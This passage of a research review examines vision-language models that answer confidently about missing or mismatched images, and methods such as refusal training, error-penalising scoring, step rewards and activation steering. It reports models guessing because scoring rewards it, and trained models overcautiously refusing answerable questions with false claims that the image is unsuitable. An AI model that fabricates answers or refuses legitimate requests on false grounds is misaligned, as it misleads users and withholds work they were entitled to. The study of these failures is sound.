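L(best model that ignores images) − L(best model that uses them) = I(A; V | Q)

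L is the average loss, and I(A; V | Q) measures how much information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

How much the image helps varies by subject. Ahmed and colleagues collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Supplying the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in the domain where it helped least and 77.3 in the domain where it helped most. Where the image adds 77 points, ordinary training strongly rewards a model for using it.

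The second proposition is simpler and explains mirages more directly. If training never pairs a question with a missing or unrelated image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does in that situation, so nothing discourages it from answering. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually come with such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v\*)

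Here v\* is the most likely image. When someone asks for the time and sends no photograph, the model answers as if it had the most typical picture of a clock, which probably shows 10:10. This fits the mirages researchers have observed, but it is an assumption. The last step also works only if one sort of image dominates. If clock pictures showed all times equally often, the average would be spread over all times.

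Training includes images of clocks in plain view, with the right time as the target, so the loss penalises misreadings. But the target is always a time, never "I can't read this". A model that can't make out the hands therefore gets the lowest loss by giving each time roughly the probability it has in the training data. It then answers by picking one of these times and stating it in an ordinary sentence.

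### Adding the images that training leaves out

If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connector to match each question with the right image out of five candidates. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with four images: its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (another X-ray, for example), and a wrong image of a different kind. The target is the correct answer for the question's own image and a refusal for the other three.

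The researchers trained ten open models this way, some more than once, which produced 15 trained versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 judged whether the replies treated a black or wrong image as if it supported the question. Before training, the models did this 45.0% to 88.2% of the time, and afterwards 2.9% to 18.1%. GPT-5.5 overcounted, since human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it flagged, but it ranked the audited versions in the same order as the annotators did.

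Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest case. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, but an X-ray of the wrong patient looks much like the right one.

To find out which examples matter, the researchers retrained the second stage on different subsets. The table shows one model's results on 500 questions.

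| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image of same kind | Mirages, wrong image of another kind | Declined with right image | Accuracy with right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
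| All four sorts of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training on right images alone made mirages almost universal, as the explanation predicts. Part of that rise may have occurred because the model also learned to answer in a few words, which leaves little room to mention a problem. Instructing the original model to answer directly was enough to raise its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After the full training, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. GPT-5.2, by contrast, did worst on missing figures when output requirements were strict.

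Training models to decline when the image was black didn't help at all when the image was wrong, and training them to decline unanswerable questions about real photographs helped only a little with black or wrong images. The training does generalise to new subjects. When the researchers left a domain out of training, the mirage rate on it averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training covered all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% while accuracy stayed about the same. So these models can learn to decline for a reason they have practised, even in new subjects, but they don't learn to notice in general that something is wrong.

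The results give less support to the theory behind the first stage. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model which ignores images can't minimise the ordinary loss combined with a contrast between right and wrong images. Such a model would give all five candidates the same score, so its contrast loss would stay at ln 5, or about 1.61. But their main experiments used a different contrast, which doesn't use the answer. When they trained with the one from the proof, mirages stayed near the original level. The first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The refusals in the second stage seem to account for nearly all of the reduction in mirages.

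Larger Qwen2.5-VL models had lower mirage rates before this training, but they still benefited from it. The rate was 45.0% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 38.6% for the one with 32 billion and 28.1% for the one with 72 billion. Training reduced it to about 10% in both larger models.

The training also makes models refuse some questions when the image is fine. Across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in random seed, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of the questions it could have tried, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

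SigLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image and a text match, can reject poor matches before the model answers, without any retraining. On Qwen, this check gave the same 6.0% mirage rate as one trained version and refused slightly fewer questions that came with the right image. But the trained version correctly answered 45.4% of questions with the right image, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the SigLIP check.

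### When a guess costs nothing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared models to students who guess on a hard exam. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*. Most popular tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and declining to answer scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy for any p above 0.

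A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence t should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3.

| Reply | Average score if errors are free | Average score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
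| Answer, 90% likely to be right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Answer, 75% likely | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer, 40% likely | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, a model gets the best expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Tripathi's visibility benchmark gives 0.25 for declining, so its threshold is 25%.

GPT-5.6 Sol Max got 66.7% on ClockBench. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3, and declining scored 0, the model would average −0.33 by answering every question, which is worse than declining them all. The human baseline of 90.7% would become 0.63.

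Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with 4,326 factual questions in text. In their safeguard, the model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. They then added a scoring rule to each question, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for each error. The safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero they used a different version that picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

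This shows that a safeguard can look worthwhile under one score and not under another, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from developers trying to raise accuracy scores. In the same experiment, when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

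The penalty works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If a model reads 40% of clocks correctly but is 90% confident each time, its expected score based on that confidence is 0.60 per clock, but its actual average is −1.40. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining prevents only the errors a model is uncertain about. The consistency safeguard has the same limit, since a model that twice counts four legs on a five-legged dog has given consistent answers.

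Kalai and colleagues also distinguish errors by their source. A model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern, so the only honest reply is to decline. Counting the letters in a word does follow a rule, but models that miscount represent it badly. Misread clocks are errors of this second kind, which better training can remove, as fine-tuning on clock pictures did.

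### Rewarding the description and the judgement separately

Developers also train models with feedback, often through a reward model, a second network that scores replies. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, argue that the usual reward is based only on the final reply, so it tends to favour confident replies whether or not the image supports them. A low score also doesn't show whether the model misdescribed the image or described it correctly and then drew too strong a conclusion.

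Their alternative has the model write a description of the image, then a judgement of whether the description gives enough information to answer, then a reply. HumblePRM, a reward model, scores each step. The researchers trained HumblePRM on 3,000 written examples. In half of them every step was sound, in a quarter the description was wrong, and in a quarter the description was right but the judgement was overconfident. One example of the last kind correctly describes some capsules as unlabelled, then treats them as vitamins. For comparison, the researchers trained a second reward model on the same examples, but with only the final reply marked.

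They then used each reward to train a small Qwen model and a somewhat larger Gemma model. They tested the models on 931 image-question pairs that three frontier models had all labeled ambiguous. A reply counted as correct only if the model declined to answer because of the ambiguity.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy on clear images | Declined ambiguous images for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.4% | 48.7% |
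| Qwen 3.5 2B | Final reply | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Each step | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final reply | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Each step | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Reddy and colleagues think Gemma's fall from 59.0% to 55.4% shows the ordinary reward pushing it towards confidence. But their check for needless refusals, which classified replies by different rules, suggests the opposite. In that check, the same training raised Gemma's abstentions on ambiguous images from 12.1% to 28.5%, and a reward for each step raised them to 38.8%. Qwen's abstentions rose from 21.8% to 72.5% with the ordinary reward and to 91.1% with HumblePRM. On clear, harmless images, Qwen declined to answer 0.3% of the time before training, 11.7% after the ordinary reward and 4.8% after HumblePRM. For Gemma, the figures were 0.2%, 1.3% and 1.8%.

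In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, rewarding each step taught abstention better than rewarding the final reply, whichever rules the judge applied. The experiment gives little support to the claim that feedback favours confidence, because both rewards gave credit for declining to answer when an image was ambiguous. An ordinary reward that never gives such credit might well do more harm, but they didn't test one. They also trained each version only once and didn't check their AI judges against people.

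### Steering a model without retraining it

Hasanov and colleagues' method, Dr. No, changes the model's activations while it reads the prompt, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On their practice questions, they looked for abstention features, which were more active when LLaVA correctly chose "Unanswerable", and answering features, which were more active when it answered correctly. Dr. No strengthens three abstention features and weakens three answering features. A gate makes these changes larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to keep the model answering questions that are answerable.

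They compared it with several simpler methods on UNK-VQA. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either accuracy is low.

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Model checks its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
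| Steering on raw activations | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No gained 17 points on unanswerable questions but lost 6 on answerable ones, or about one in six of its correct answers. It scored best overall, but only half a point above steering without the autoencoder. The prompt made LLaVA refuse nearly everything, and even with Dr. No added, the model got only 4.0% of the answerable questions right.

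Dr. No had mixed results on MM-UPD, which pairs each unanswerable question with a solvable version and requires a model to handle both correctly. When the image didn't match the question, Dr. No raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method. When the options didn't fit the question, it reached 45.5%, but the prompt alone reached 50.5%. When the right option was missing, Dr. No reached 30.2%, while rejecting answers with a low probability reached 41.3%.

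### What developers ask of a model that is unsure

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could do serious harm.

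In one of the document's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. A good reply says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. Replying "It looks like ibuprofen" breaks the rules, and so does "I can't answer that", because it gives the user nothing to do next.

Unlike most tests, this ranking gives credit for hedging, but it doesn't assign values to the outcomes. If the five outcomes were worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3, a confident answer would be best above 91% confidence, a hedged answer between 56% and 91%, and declining below 56%. Other values would move these boundaries, so two developers could both follow the ranking and build models that behave very differently.

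Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a similar balance. The blog post *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists being calibrated as part of honesty. A web summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's view that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest.

Public tests don't show how well models follow such rules with images. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the *Model Spec* on 87% of prompts and GPT-4o on 72%, but all 596 prompts are text only. OpenAI measures behaviour with images internally.

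The pill bottle is blurry, and in a similar example glare covers a printed page. The blur and the glare are both visible in the picture, so a model could pass by describing the photograph. Neither example involves a sharp photograph that the model misreads.

### The price of declining

Two TIDE training runs on the same Qwen model show that the preferred level of caution depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The figures are for questions paired with the right image. Wrong answers are calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from the total, and the last column applies the penalty of 3.

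| Training run | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 0.53 | −0.79 |
| More cautious | 45.7% | 25.0% | 29.3% | 0.46 | −0.42 |

The bolder run is more accurate, with about 7 more right answers per hundred questions, but it also gives about 15 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores one point, the cautious run scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than half a point. If a wrong answer loses three points, both runs score below zero, and neither is reliable enough for a user to whom errors matter that much.

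Ahmed and colleagues count it as a false abstention whenever a model is given the right image and declines to answer. This term, like TRAPSBench's scoring, is based on the assumption that the model could have answered correctly, but many of these refusals must have replaced wrong answers.

A model can still be far too cautious. When the researchers had the untrained Qwen model first decide whether the image supported the question, the mirage rate fell to 0.8%, but the model declined 71.4% of the questions with the right image. Few people would keep using a model like that. Someone who can't see the photograph would lose many useful answers and may have nobody else to ask, but they are also the least able to catch a confident mistake about a medicine dose.

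A model should be more certain before answering a question about a medicine dose than one about the label on a jar of jam. If it is trained to one fixed level of caution, it will be too cautious for some questions and not cautious enough for others. This is a good argument for Kalai and colleagues' idea of stating the penalty for errors in the prompt. In ordinary use, people rarely say how much a mistake would matter, so the model would have to infer it from the question.

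### Does the training carry over to misread images?

TIDE teaches models to answer when the image fits the question and decline when it doesn't. A clear photograph of a clock fits a question about the time, so the training target is always the correct time, even if the model can't read the hands. The training therefore doesn't directly encourage models to admit when they can't see something.

Even so, some of the training seems to carry over to blurred images, which its examples hadn't included. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images and tested a version of Qwen that had gone through only the second stage of training. Under the heaviest blur, its refusals rose from 22% to 75%, while the accuracy of its remaining answers fell only from about 65% to 59%. The untrained model's refusals rose from 10% to 27%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers fell from about 50% to 32%. The trained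 model had thus learned to decline many images it could no longer read. But blur is visible, and earlier tests had shown that models deal best with visible obstacles.

Sharp images provide a better clue. All of TIDE's refusals begin with the same token, so lowering that token's score makes a trained model decline less often. In one run, this reduced refusals on right images from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 54.0%. The model therefore got about 45% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 64% of those it had already been answering. It had tended to refuse questions it was more likely to get wrong, although nobody had trained it on its own mistakes.

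This is a weak signal, since nearly half of those refusals had withheld a right answer. It may also reflect the subject rather than the particular image. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a model trained this way may often treat the one it is given as the wrong one. It may also be bad at reading X-rays, and the two together would be enough to produce the pattern. On HallusionBench, a test of illusions and charts, the full training made no clear difference. The model got 56.2% right before it and 56.7% after. However, that score counts right answers, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become better at choosing when to decline.

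When the trained model does decline to read a legible clock, its standard refusal, that the image "does not show what the question is asking about", is false. Grok 4 made the same kind of mistake on ClockBench when it called valid clocks invalid. A user who believes the refusal will take another photograph, which won't help.

The other two methods also leave misread images out or handle them awkwardly. Hasanov and colleagues selected their features from questions that LLaVA had handled correctly, so answerable questions that it got wrong did not affect the selection. In one of HumblePRM's training examples, a clear photograph shows a baseball team, but the written description calls the uniforms too blurred to read and the reply declines to name the team. Reddy and colleagues mark both as wrong. That is fair, because the photograph isn't blurred, but a model that couldn't read the shirts would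 get no credit for declining. None of the examples they print has a model attribute the problem to its own reading rather than to the photograph.

Training can reward that kind of admission only if the target depends on what the particular model gets right. *VL-Calibration* did this for stated confidence with some success, but Kim and Moon's models learned little more from their own results than their overall accuracy.
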